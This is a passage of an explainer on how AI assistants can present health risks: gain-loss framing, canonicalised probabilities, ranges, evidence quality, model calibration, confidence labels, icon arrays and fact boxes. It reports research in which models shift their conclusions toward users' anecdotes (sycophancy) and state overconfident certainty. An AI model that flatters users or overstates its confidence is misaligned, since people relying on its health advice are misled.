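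The options a user lists can also affect the answer. Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026), in *Beyond Binary Audits*, asked models whether to give patients a one-week or four-week supply of an opioid after surgery. GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert's choice of one week in 86% of cases. When the researchers added "two weeks" and "none of the above", agreement fell to 59%, although the patients were the same. Giving the models clinical guidelines reduced this effect on average but did not remove it.

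### Putting the probability in a standard form

One remedy is canonicalization, rewriting a probability in a standard form before the model gives advice. Suppose one user writes: "My doctor recommends a treatment for my chronic condition. It has a 60% chance of improving my health. Should I take it?" Another user describes the same treatment as having "a 40% chance of not improving my health". Canonicalization turns both questions into the same prompt: "My doctor recommends a treatment for my chronic condition. The chance that it improves my health is 60%, and the chance that it does not is 40%. Should I take it?"

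Zhang and colleagues compared this with an instruction to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. They used three models and 32 scenarios.

| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Rise in risk rating with loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Conversational wording plus the instruction | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Canonicalized probability | 6.7% | −0.01 |

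Canonicalization works almost by definition, because it turns both users' questions into the same text. The remaining 6.7% is about what random variation between repeated answers would produce. The result for the instruction is more informative. Two thirds of the changes remained even though the instruction specified exactly what to ignore. Developers therefore have good reason to rewrite the probability rather than rely on an instruction alone.

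Rewriting the question is harder outside an experiment. The researchers knew both probabilities, but a real user might write "it often fails" or describe several possible outcomes. "Not improving" could mean staying the same or getting worse, and the rewritten question must keep that distinction. Advice that is consistent across wordings can still be wrong.

### Questions that lean one way

Many health questions contain no probability to rewrite. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of questions such as "Does [treatment] work for [condition]?" and "Does [treatment] not work for [condition]?" Some questions mentioned a friend, a relative or online testimonials. Eight models answered both versions using the same summaries of clinical trials, and another model judged whether the two answers gave the same conclusion about the evidence.

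When the models answered the positive question twice, their two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time. When they answered one positive and one negative question, agreement fell to 72.0%. The effect appeared for all 12 types of single question, including those with anecdotes, and was about as large in plain language as in technical language. But repeating the same question still produced different conclusions in almost a quarter of cases, which is a bigger problem than the 4 percentage points added by changing the wording.

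The gap was wider in longer conversations. The user asked how effective or ineffective the treatment was, mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, drew a conclusion, and then thanked the assistant for its supposed advice. The answers to the two versions agreed 78.4% of the time when both versions were positive and 70.7% when one was negative. The gap is partly due to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, since the two versions give different anecdotes and opinions. Still, a friend's experience should not change what the assistant reports about the trials.

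Wording had a much smaller effect here than in the test by Zhang and colleagues. One likely reason is that these models had evidence to summarise, while the models in that test had to recommend an action with few facts. No study has compared the two tasks directly.

### Does more information help?

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026), Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether models rely less on wording when they can read more about the options. The models chose between a safe option and a gamble in scenarios about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Before choosing, they could open up to four of seven cards with details such as cost, reliability and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

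| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap was usually smaller with cards, but for GPT-4o-mini it was larger with four cards than with none. The researchers had decided that a gap of up to 10 points would matter little in practice. They could be confident that the gap was below 10 points in only 2 of the 18 results with cards.

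The cards may have reduced the models' sensitivity to wording by less than the table suggests. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording. The prompt also changed from one step to two when cards were available, which could explain part of the fall between no cards and two cards. Developers therefore cannot assume that retrieving more documents will remove the effect of wording.

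### Are reasoning models immune?

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely unaffected by gain-loss framing, while conversational models were more sensitive to it than people were. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explained the difference.

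But Zhang and colleagues also tested one of those reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it changed its recommendation in 32.6% of groups. Three differences between the tasks could explain this.

Ge and colleagues stated every payoff, so a model could calculate which option was better on average. In one problem, the model could choose between an 80% chance of winning 5,000, worth 4,000 on average, and a certain 3,500. The scenarios about treatments and investments gave a probability of success but not how good success would be or how bad failure would be, so a model could not make the same calculation.

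Second, the loss version of the gamble was a different problem, a choice between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. A model that chooses by average outcome should take the gamble in the first version and the certain loss in the second, and Ge and colleagues counted this switch as consistent. Their test shows whether a model calculates equally well with gains and losses, but not whether it recognises two descriptions of the same outcome.

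Third, the models could choose only A or B. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, 98% of the changes involved the answer "uncertain", and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.2% of groups. A test without an "uncertain" option could miss most of the effect.

Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios would make a useful follow-up test for reasoning models. The scenarios describe the same outcomes in two ways, and in half of them both options save the same number on average, so a calculation does not favour either. The researchers tested no reasoning models, and they switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning step.

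### Stating both outcomes

The obvious remedy is to give both figures: "Of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die." In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival rates, either alone or with death rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only death rates. The systematic review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* similarly reports that people found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable when they read only the negative frame than when they read the positive frame or both.

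Giving both survival and death rates therefore seems to prevent the effect of seeing only death rates. It may not be neutral, because in these studies people who saw both reacted much like people who saw only survival rates. People who saw both may have given more weight to survival, or those who saw only survival rates may have worked out the death rates themselves.

In another experiment in the same review, people were more likely to prefer hormone therapy with chemotherapy over hormone therapy alone when their chart showed deaths and their causes as well as survival. This suggests that showing deaths can change a choice, but the fuller chart also gave people new information, so the difference may not be due to framing alone.

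Sensible Medicine's *The Effects of Framing*, a commentary for doctors, recommends presenting both frames and talking further if the patient's preference changes. An assistant could do the same when a user has based a decision on one figure. If someone wants an operation because "90% survive", the assistant could ask whether they would still choose it knowing that 10 in 100 die.

### Choosing the less alarming wording

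Some bioethicists argue that a doctor may choose the least alarming wording, such as "90 survive", to persuade a patient to accept the better treatment. They reason that the figure is true and the patient remains free to refuse. An assistant could do the same by always stating survival rates and the share of people who avoid a side effect.

The main objection to one-sided framing is that it steers patients. Yeo argues that patients expect precise survival and death rates from a doctor, and that a one-sided figure misleads anyone who reads it as a minimum. Their consent may then rest on a misunderstanding. Yeo would allow such framing only if it prevents great harm or greatly improves the patient's autonomy, and only if it is reasonably effective and no honest alternative works as well. Calming the patient is a weak justification because it applies more to breaking bad news than to choosing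 a treatment.

This argument depends partly on Mandel's disputed finding. Yeo replies that a reasonable suspicion is enough, because a doctor can avoid the problem by adding "exactly" or giving both figures. Giving both figures is usually better for an assistant, because "exactly 10 die" sounds too precise for an estimate.

Steering people through framing is a problem even when they understand the numbers perfectly. A patient who accepts an operation because of how its risks were framed has not been given a reason to prefer it. The same is true of a patient swayed by a relative figure that an assistant picked because it sounds more impressive. An assistant often knows less than a doctor about what the patient values, and its developer's choice of frame could push millions of users in the same direction.

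An assistant that favours one option can say so: "Of 100 people like you, about 90 survive this operation and 10 die. I would still consider it, because more people are alive five years after surgery than after radiation. If avoiding the early risk matters more to you, radiation may be the better choice." The user can then question or reject that reason.

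## Uncertain estimates and the chance that the answer is wrong

Suppose a user asks how likely a medicine is to cause headaches, and an assistant replies, "I'm fairly confident the risk is probably around 4%." This reply mixes three quantities. The first is the chance of a headache, 4 in 100. The second is the uncertainty of that estimate, since studies may have found anything from 2 to 7 in 100. The third is the chance that the assistant's answer is wrong, perhaps because it invented the figure or looked up the wrong drug. The range from 2 to 7 doesn't account for such mistakes, so if the assistant looked up the wrong drug, the true figure could be 30 in 100.

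An assistant can use separate sentences for the risk, the uncertainty in the estimate, and the possibility that the answer is wrong: "Of 100 adults like you who take this medicine for a year, about 4 get headaches. The figure ranged from 2 to 7 in 100 across studies, most of them small. I took these numbers from the summary you uploaded and have not checked them against the studies." The last sentence gives the user a reason for caution and something to check, but no percentage, because models are often bad at estimating how likely they are to be wrong.

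### What a range covers

The most common range in medical research is the 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Larger studies give narrower intervals. For example, if 4 of 100 people in a trial get headaches, the interval runs from about 2 to 10 in 100, but if 40 of 1,000 people do, it runs from about 3 to 5 in 100.

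A confidence interval allows only for chance in who took part, not for problems such as a badly designed study or biased data collection. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, call these problems indirect uncertainty because they concern the evidence behind a number rather than the number itself.

A range can also describe differences between people. "2 to 7 in 100" might mean that studies disagree, or that the risk is 2 in 100 for younger patients and 7 in 100 for older ones. In the second case the user can find out which figure applies to them, so an assistant should explain what its range means.

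The range should come from research, not from the model's own guesses. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* compared asking models for several estimates of a probability with also asking for a weight for each estimate. Asking for weights increased the average error by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

### How readers react to a range

The Making Numbers Meaningful review found little firm evidence on showing uncertainty. Ancker and colleagues collected 12 findings from comparisons of a single figure with a range or a graph of the uncertainty. In five of them, the risk seemed larger or more worrying when people saw the uncertainty, and the other seven showed no difference. They grade this evidence as insufficient, along with the evidence on how showing uncertainty affects trust (five findings) and intentions (one finding). In three other findings,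 a sentence such as "we cannot predict the future of any individual person" did not change how large a risk seemed. They grade this evidence as moderate in one table of the article and weak in another.

A larger experiment has since tested the effect on trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed 10,519 people in 12 countries a statement that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. Some participants also saw "(range between 10% and 34%)". Others read that there was some uncertainty about the percentage, which could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows how much each addition changed trust on a seven-point scale.

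| Addition | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Statement that there is some uncertainty | −0.26 | −0.12 |

All of these effects were small, but the vague statement lowered trust more than the range did. In a second experiment with 2,309 people in the UK, the range did not significantly affect trust, while the vague statement again lowered trust in the number. An assistant that knows the range therefore has little reason to say only "this figure is uncertain".

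The range may have reduced trust so little because many readers took little notice of it. In the second experiment, participants who read a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 rated the number as no more uncertain than did those who saw 591 alone. Perhaps both groups already assumed that a forecast was uncertain. But the top of the range was almost three times the bottom, and an assistant can't assume that readers will understand this just from seeing both numbers.

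The five studies in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* found that people generally notice uncertainty when a message states it in words or numbers, but not when the only sign of it is a word such as "about" or "estimated". "About 4 in 100" is still a reasonable way to write an estimate, but readers won't learn from it that the true figure could be 7 in 100.

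Other research also suggests caution about giving ranges. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* describes experiments in which people treated the upper end of a range as the most reliable figure, and it notes that lay readers largely ignore or misunderstand confidence intervals. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups in which a confidence interval for the benefit of mammography confused less-educated women and reduced their trust, while more-educated women generally wanted to see it. The review also reports that ranges make a source seem honest and competent to some people but dishonest or incompetent to a smaller group, so an average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions.

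Giving the most likely figure before the range, as in "about 4 in 100, with studies ranging from 2 to 7", may discourage readers from settling on the 7. None of these experiments tested this order in an assistant's answer.

### Saying how good the evidence is

Schneider and colleagues tested the effect of telling people how good the evidence behind a message is. They showed 2,140 Americans versions of an infographic, originally published with a study in *The Lancet*, on whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. All versions gave the same risk figures, but some described the evidence as high quality and others as low quality. The second of the two experiments also included a version that didn't mention the quality of the evidence.

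In the first experiment, people who saw a "low" rating trusted the information less than people who saw a "high" rating (4.11 against 4.74 on a seven-point scale). They also thought eye protection was less effective and were less inclined to wear it. In the second experiment, people who saw no rating responded much like those who saw "high".

This is a strong argument for telling readers when the evidence is poor, because those who are told nothing about its quality appear to assume that it is good. The original infographic rated the evidence on eye protection as low quality, so leaving out the rating would have given people too much confidence in it. Schneider and colleagues describe a dilemma, because disclosing a low rating could discourage people from taking a useful precaution. That is a real concern for a health agency in a pandemic. An assistant answering one person's question has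 less reason to worry about making a treatment less appealing, since people should trust weak evidence less.

A rating such as "low quality" means that better research could change the estimate, but a reader may take it to mean that the treatment doesn't work. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports trials in the United States and Norway that tested a plain-language description of how sure people could be that wearing glasses affects the chance of catching COVID-19. In the US trial, the description raised the share of people who understood this correctly from 21% to 37%. The Norwegian trial also found an increase, but it could have been due to chance.

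More than six in ten Americans in that comparison misjudged how sure they could be, even with plain language. Giving a margin of error did not clearly make up for leaving out a description of the overall certainty. Among Norwegians who saw no such description, 42.5% answered correctly without a margin of error and 46.5% with one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

An assistant could give the range and then the main reason to doubt it: "Most of these studies were small and lasted only a few weeks, so better research could change this figure." Users then don't have to interpret a rating, and the reason may help them judge whether the weakness matters to them. Someone who plans to take the medicine for years has more reason to worry about short studies than someone who needs it for a week.

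### What people infer from a fluent answer

Users also have to judge whether the assistant got its facts right, usually from the text of the answer alone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements with the models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, for example, a model assigns a probability to each option before it produces an answer.

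The researchers asked people to rate how likely each answer was to be correct, based on the model's explanation. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and counted how often the correct answer had the higher rating, which would be 50% of the time if people were guessing.

| Model | Using the model's internal probability | Using people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
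| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. People also tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People were least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The typical long explanation had only 64 to 115 words, which is short for a modern assistant. Several paragraphs about a drug could therefore make its risk figure seem more reliable without adding any evidence for it.

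People responded to hedging by giving lower confidence ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" than to answers that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence was closer to how often the model's answers were right, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, not a test of an assistant that adjusted its wording.

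Hedging helps only if the assistant does it more often when it is wrong, so hedging every answer would not help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less likely to accept an AI system's answers but did not make their decisions more accurate.

### Whether a model's stated confidence means anything

Many developers can't see a model's internal probabilities, so they ask the model to state its confidence as a number. How well that number matches the model's accuracy varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. In the question-answering audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable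 5 was close to calibrated on ordinary questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

The gap can be much larger on hard problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It predicted an average success rate of 61.7% and achieved 10.3%.

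The researchers also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The model scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time. The test was bound to make the model look somewhat overconfident because it left out every problem the model expected to fail on. Looking up a side effect is much easier than settling a conjecture, so the size of this gap doesn't apply to health questions.

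A poorly calibrated model's confidence numbers can still be useful for comparing its answers if it gives higher numbers to the better ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models do this on the narrow task of identifying which answer a teenager had written. Five of six leading models were not correct more often when they were more confident. The paper cites training as a possible cause, because methods that reward a model for successful answers tend to make it overconfident.

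*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also found that equivalent ways of asking a model how confident it is in the same answer could change its confidence score enough to reverse a decision based on a cut-off. Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not reliably reveal errors, because it can make the same mistake each time. The paper recommends using low confidence as a signal to check an answer. An assistant could do this without showing the user that score, for example by searching for a second source before it gives a risk.

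If the assistant does show its confidence as a percentage, users may not know what it means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about labels such as "85% confident". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. In an answer about side effects, users could also mistake "85%" for the risk of a side effect.

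The researchers then showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants rated answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.62 for those marked low confidence. Correct and incorrect answers also scored 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence label and the answer's correctness therefore had about the same small effect on ratings.

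Warren and colleagues assigned the confidence labels at random, so the experiment can't show whether accurate labels would help people. It does show that inaccurate labels can affect trust. When participants learned whether the answer was correct, those who had seen high confidence lost more trust on average than those who had seen low confidence.

More detailed displays of uncertainty can have side effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Showing uncertainty about the relations between pieces of information made people less likely to click on links or search the web. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking for themselves.

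### Warnings about AI

Most assistants instead show a general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes". In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues mentioned earlier, 116 of the 500 participants saw only this disclaimer and the other 384 read cards about specific risks. The four versions of the cards described either the general risks of language models or the risks of using them for health information, with or without an explanation of how the models' design causes these problems.

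Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the disclaimer, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, while explaining the causes had no significant effect. Confidence in deciding when to rely on an assistant averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

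The results depended on what people already knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two quiz questions. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew the least trusted AI the most and were most sure about when to rely on it. The cards lowered trust most in this group. People who knew more about AI were more confident in their decisions if they had read the cards. The researchers made at least ten comparisons of this kind. After a standard correction for that many tests, the result on confidence would remain statistically significant, but the result on trust would not.

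The experiment tested warnings about AI, not formats for medical probabilities, so it can't show whether "4 in 100" is clearer than "4%" or whether a range helps. It also didn't measure whether people relied on AI at the right times. However, participants' comments suggest why the cards left people no surer of what to do. Many wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. An assistant could be more specific by saying, "You can check this figure in the side-effects section of the leaflet."

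### How much to tell the user

An answer with a risk, a range, a rating of the evidence, a confidence score and a disclaimer would be candid, but many people would struggle to find the part they needed. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* advises against always telling patients how uncertain a risk estimate is. It points out that a single risk already involves uncertainty, since a patient who hears that 30 in 100 people like them will die within five years doesn't know whether they will be one of the 30. A range adds a second layer of uncertainty, which can be hard to explain.

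Whether the range is worth including depends partly on the decision. Someone who would accept the medicine at any headache risk below 10 in 100 will make the same choice whether the true figure is 2 or 7. Someone whose limit is 5 in 100 might not, and needs to know that the evidence doesn't show whether the risk is above that limit. An assistant rarely knows the user's limit, so briefly stating the range is a sensible default when the estimate is uncertain. The assistant can leave the details of the studies for a follow-up question.

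Admitting uncertainty may also protect trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that COVID-19 vaccines were less effective than an official had first said. Trust in the official generally fell, but less among people whose first message had mentioned uncertainty. Risk estimates change as new studies appear, so an assistant that gives "exactly 4%" today may look unreliable when it gives 6% next year.

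Besides being harder to remember, extra digits can give false precision, and the margin of error shows how much. Suppose a risk calculator returns 12.37%. For a risk p measured in n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a study of 1,000 people puts a risk at about 12%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 14%. It would take about 170 million people to be sure of the percentage's second decimal place, even if the study had no other flaws.

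*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people often use round numbers to signal approximation, but that numbers from a machine can imply unwarranted precision. An assistant could report the calculator's result as "about 12 in 100, and plausibly between 10 and 14". The same applies to its confidence in its own answers. "I am 87.4% sure" would be falsely precise even from a fairly well-calibrated model, because a slightly different prompt could have produced another number.

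## Charts, tables and checks that the reader has understood

A chart can show readers how many people a risk affects and how many it doesn't, which they would otherwise have to imagine. An icon array for a 4% risk of headaches might have ten rows of ten figures, 4 coloured and 96 white, so that readers can see and count both the cases and the total.

Some charts show only the four coloured figures, so the reader has to keep the other 96 in mind, which makes denominator neglect more likely. Ancker and colleagues rate as strong the evidence that people judge a risk to be larger when they see only the affected cases. Five highly credible findings showed this effect, some with icon arrays and others with bar charts. Several other findings, mostly of moderate credibility, showed no difference, and results on how worried people feel are inconsistent.

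A full array has the opposite effect when it replaces a number. In seven of 12 findings, people thought a chance was smaller, or worried about it less, when they saw the array instead of a percentage or a frequency such as "4 in 100". But adding a full array to a frequency generally did not change their impression. An assistant that gives both is therefore unlikely to make the risk seem larger or smaller than the frequency alone would.

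### What charts help people do

The table shows other grades from the Making Numbers Meaningful review, with the number of findings in brackets.

| Choice | Outcome | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human figures or blocks | Recall | Better with human figures | Strong (2) |
| Human figures or blocks | Perceived risk | No difference | Strong (3) |
| Coloured icons grouped or scattered | Picking the larger or smaller risk | Better when grouped | Moderate (4) |
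| Coloured icons grouped or scattered | Perceived risk and worry | No difference | Moderate (8) |
| Bar chart or icon array | Perceived risk | Higher with a bar chart | Moderate (2) |
| Chart with numbers, or either alone | Calculation | Better with both | Moderate (8) |
| Full array or affected cases alone | Recall | Better with a full array | Weak (1) |

Grouping the coloured icons is the better default, because scattering them makes two arrays harder to compare. Scattering is meant to show that nobody can predict who will be affected.

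The evidence that putting numbers on a chart helps people calculate is clearer than the evidence for bar charts in particular. Ancker and colleagues summarise the result as a benefit of bar charts with data labels, but four of the five favourable findings came from adding icon arrays to numbers, and only one came from adding a bar chart. The paper that tested the bar chart also reported two comparisons in which graphics did not help.

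*Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons* (Kandel, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three layouts for comparing two risks: two charts side by side, the same pair with the difference highlighted, and a single chart with the difference highlighted. In one experiment people estimated the difference between two values, and in the other they chose between two drugs. Icon arrays did well on both tasks, as did side-by-side charts with the difference highlighted. People with lower literacy made more wrong choices when the side-by-side charts had no highlighting.

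Participants saw the charts only briefly, because the researchers wanted to know what people take in at a glance. The results may not apply to someone who studies a chart before an operation, but they fit a user skimming a chat.

### Interactive charts

Software can also animate a chart or let the reader change it. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* found 181 studies of graphics, of which only 24 included animation or interaction. In some, people experienced a chance by spinning an electronic dial or clicking on squares to see which ones hid an affected person. This was meant to teach them more than reading about the chance would. Compared with static graphics, these simulations did not improve knowledge or recall, or change how large the risk seemed.

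Some interactive charts did better than numbers alone, but a static chart might have done just as well. Others did harm, as in one study where people who drew a graph of the probabilities themselves became worse at choosing the better treatment. Using a calculator to see how different habits would change their risk of cancer or diabetes did not help people judge that risk more accurately.

Ancker and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Okan and colleagues, people calculated more accurately when icon arrays were animated and came with questions to reflect on. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics* describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that the animation did not improve understanding. The questions may therefore have helped more than the animation, and a chatbot can ask questions without any graphics.

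### Fact boxes

A fact box is a short table of outcomes with and without a treatment. This one uses the invented medicine from the section on comparing risks:

| Out of 1,000 people in one year | Without the medicine | With the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Get the infection | 6 | 3 |
| Get kidney damage | 2 | 5 |

Readers can compare across a row to see what the medicine changes, and down a column to see which outcome is more common. The layout also helps to prevent mismatched framing, because every cell uses the same unit.

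People found specific risks and benefits more accurately in a fact box than in a paragraph in the randomised trial where participants sometimes mistook the denominator for the size of the study. A table helped in one of two other experiments and made no difference in the second. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence that tables help people find a number as weak, and the evidence on whether they help people pick the larger risk as insufficient.

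Extra text can make the box harder to use. In one experiment, people found fewer of the numbers when the box came with reading instructions or when its cells contained whole sentences. In another experiment, people read percentages from the box more accurately than frequencies or a mixture of the two. Percentages would suit larger risks better than the ones above, which would need decimals.

In one study, people answered questions about how many were affected more accurately with a table than with charts, but were worse at identifying differences. An assistant that uses a table could state the differences in a sentence below it: "The medicine prevents 3 infections and causes 3 cases of kidney damage in every 1,000 people."

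### What a chat window can show

Many assistants can display a table, and some can draw a chart or generate an image, but a phone's small screen limits all of these. The three columns of a fact box fit, but a table comparing five treatments may force the reader to scroll sideways and lose sight of the row labels. An array of 100 icons also fits, but the much larger arrays that can be useful for very rare events do not. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* describes an experiment that used an array of a million dots, one of them red, to show the chance of a rare blood clot. A phone screen with 3 million pixels would have only three pixels for each dot.

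A voice assistant has no picture to show, and listeners cannot look back at a number they missed. It can still describe both parts of an array: "Out of 100 people, 4 get headaches and 96 do not." With several outcomes, it could give one at a time and offer to send the table. These adaptations are reasonable, but none of the chart experiments tested them.

If an assistant draws an icon array with an image generator, the number of icons may be wrong. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on requests for pictures of 1 to 100 objects. The score falls in proportion to the error, so a picture with 50 objects instead of 100 would get about 0.5 if the counting software counted it correctly. For requests of up to 25 objects of one kind, the best commercial system scored below 0.75. For 76 to 100 objects, which is the size of a typical icon array, none scored above 0.16.

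The scores for large numbers are rough because the software that counted the objects can miss some in a crowded picture, and people who counted the same pictures often disagreed too. Some of the images date from early 2025. But *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), a separate study that used human counters, found similar trouble in five open models. For requests of two to eight objects, the models usually produced more objects when asked for more. Soon after ten, the requested number stopped affecting how many objects two of the models produced, while two others followed it only loosely up to 25.

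Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that objects merge when they compete for the same space. If n objects land at random among M possible places, the expected number lost is roughly:

n(n − 1) ÷ 2M

With 1,000 places, an average of about 0.05 objects go missing when the image should show 10, and about 5 when it should show 100. Asking for a grid should reduce these losses, and grids did score better (0.45) than natural scenes (0.31) or random layouts (0.32). The formula covers only missing objects, but the models sometimes drew too many.

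Neither study tested icon arrays, and a literature search found no study that counted the icons in arrays drawn by AI. Developers don't need to wait for such a study, because a few lines of code can draw exactly 100 figures and colour exactly 4. The assistant still has to give the code the right number, since colouring 4 of the 100 figures for a risk of 0.4% would overstate the risk tenfold.

### Readers who find numbers difficult

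Numeracy can matter a great deal when readers have to compare numbers themselves. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* reports an experiment in which people were told that 5 of 100 patients who took a drug died, compared with 80 of 800 who did not take it. The drug halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, but a reader who compares only the 5 deaths with the 80 would think it prevented about 94% of deaths. When people saw only the numbers, 71% of those with low numeracy overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy.

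Icon arrays and matching denominators both help with such calculations. Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Fracture Probability*, reports that arrays improve understanding even among people with very low numeracy. An assistant can therefore match denominators without first checking a user's numeracy. Numeracy made little difference to the 1-in-X effect or to how people responded to heart age, so it seems to matter more for comparing and calculating than for forming an impression of a single risk.

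People with different levels of numeracy may also accept treatment at different levels of risk. Nguyen describes an international project that asked women who had osteoporosis or were at risk of fractures how high their fracture risk would have to be before they accepted a prescription. The median was 10% among women with higher numeracy and 5% among those with lower numeracy. Perhaps 5% sounds larger to someone who rarely works with percentages, or the two groups differ in what they fear. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is a reason to ask how a user interprets a number instead of assuming.

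Few studies ask people with limited health literacy, who find it hard to understand and use health information, what they want from a risk message. Richter, Giroldi and colleagues held focus groups in the Netherlands with six such people, eight family doctors and 11 experts (*Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy*, 2025). Most of the six found words such as "small risk" too vague. They preferred pictures combined with numbers, and found icon arrays easier to understand than bar graphs. But one doctor with almost 40 years of experience said that even icon arrays were often too abstract for these patients.

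The six people with limited health literacy wanted to hear about every treatment option, but some did not want to hear about every risk. One said that after hearing the words "blood clot", he would stop listening and no longer want the operation. The six also doubted that they would read a decision aid alone at home, and preferred to go through it with a doctor. A chatbot user is often alone, so an assistant could start with the options and the main risks, then ask how much more detail the user wants. Six people cannot represent everyone with limited health literacy, and their preferences don't show which format they would understand best.

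### Comparisons with everyday risks

Doctors sometimes explain a small risk by comparing it with a familiar one. One doctor in the focus groups told patients that a rare event was about as likely as someone being run over by the large bus that used the narrow street outside the practice, but doubted the estimate was accurate. Other doctors also found such comparisons helpful.

Some people with limited health literacy were confused when a conversation about their health suddenly turned to falling off a bicycle. One said she could also fall off the pavement and break her neck, so hearing about one more danger was not useful to her. An expert added that comparing a vaccine's risk with the risk of a lightning strike can make a person's worry seem foolish.

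Another reason for caution comes from experiments with number lines on which each step multiplies the risk and other risks are shown for comparison. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people perceive a risk as larger, and worry about it more, when they see it on such a line than when they read it as "1 in X". The experiments can't show whether the line or the comparisons caused the effect.

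Comparing a reader's risk with other people's may be more useful than comparing it with the risk of an unrelated activity, such as cycling. In two findings, people were better at saying whether their own risk was above or below average when they also saw the average, though this evidence is weak. An assistant could write, "About 7 in 100 people with your history get this disease, compared with 5 in 100 people your age overall." Both figures concern the same disease, so the reader doesn't have to relate two different kinds of risk.

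### Asking the reader to restate the risk

In teach-back, a doctor asks the patient to explain the information in their own words, then clears up any misunderstanding. Experts in the focus groups advised asking about one specific point during the conversation rather than for a summary of everything at the end. One suggested question was "How would you describe the two options to your husband?" The people with limited health literacy also found teach-back helpful.

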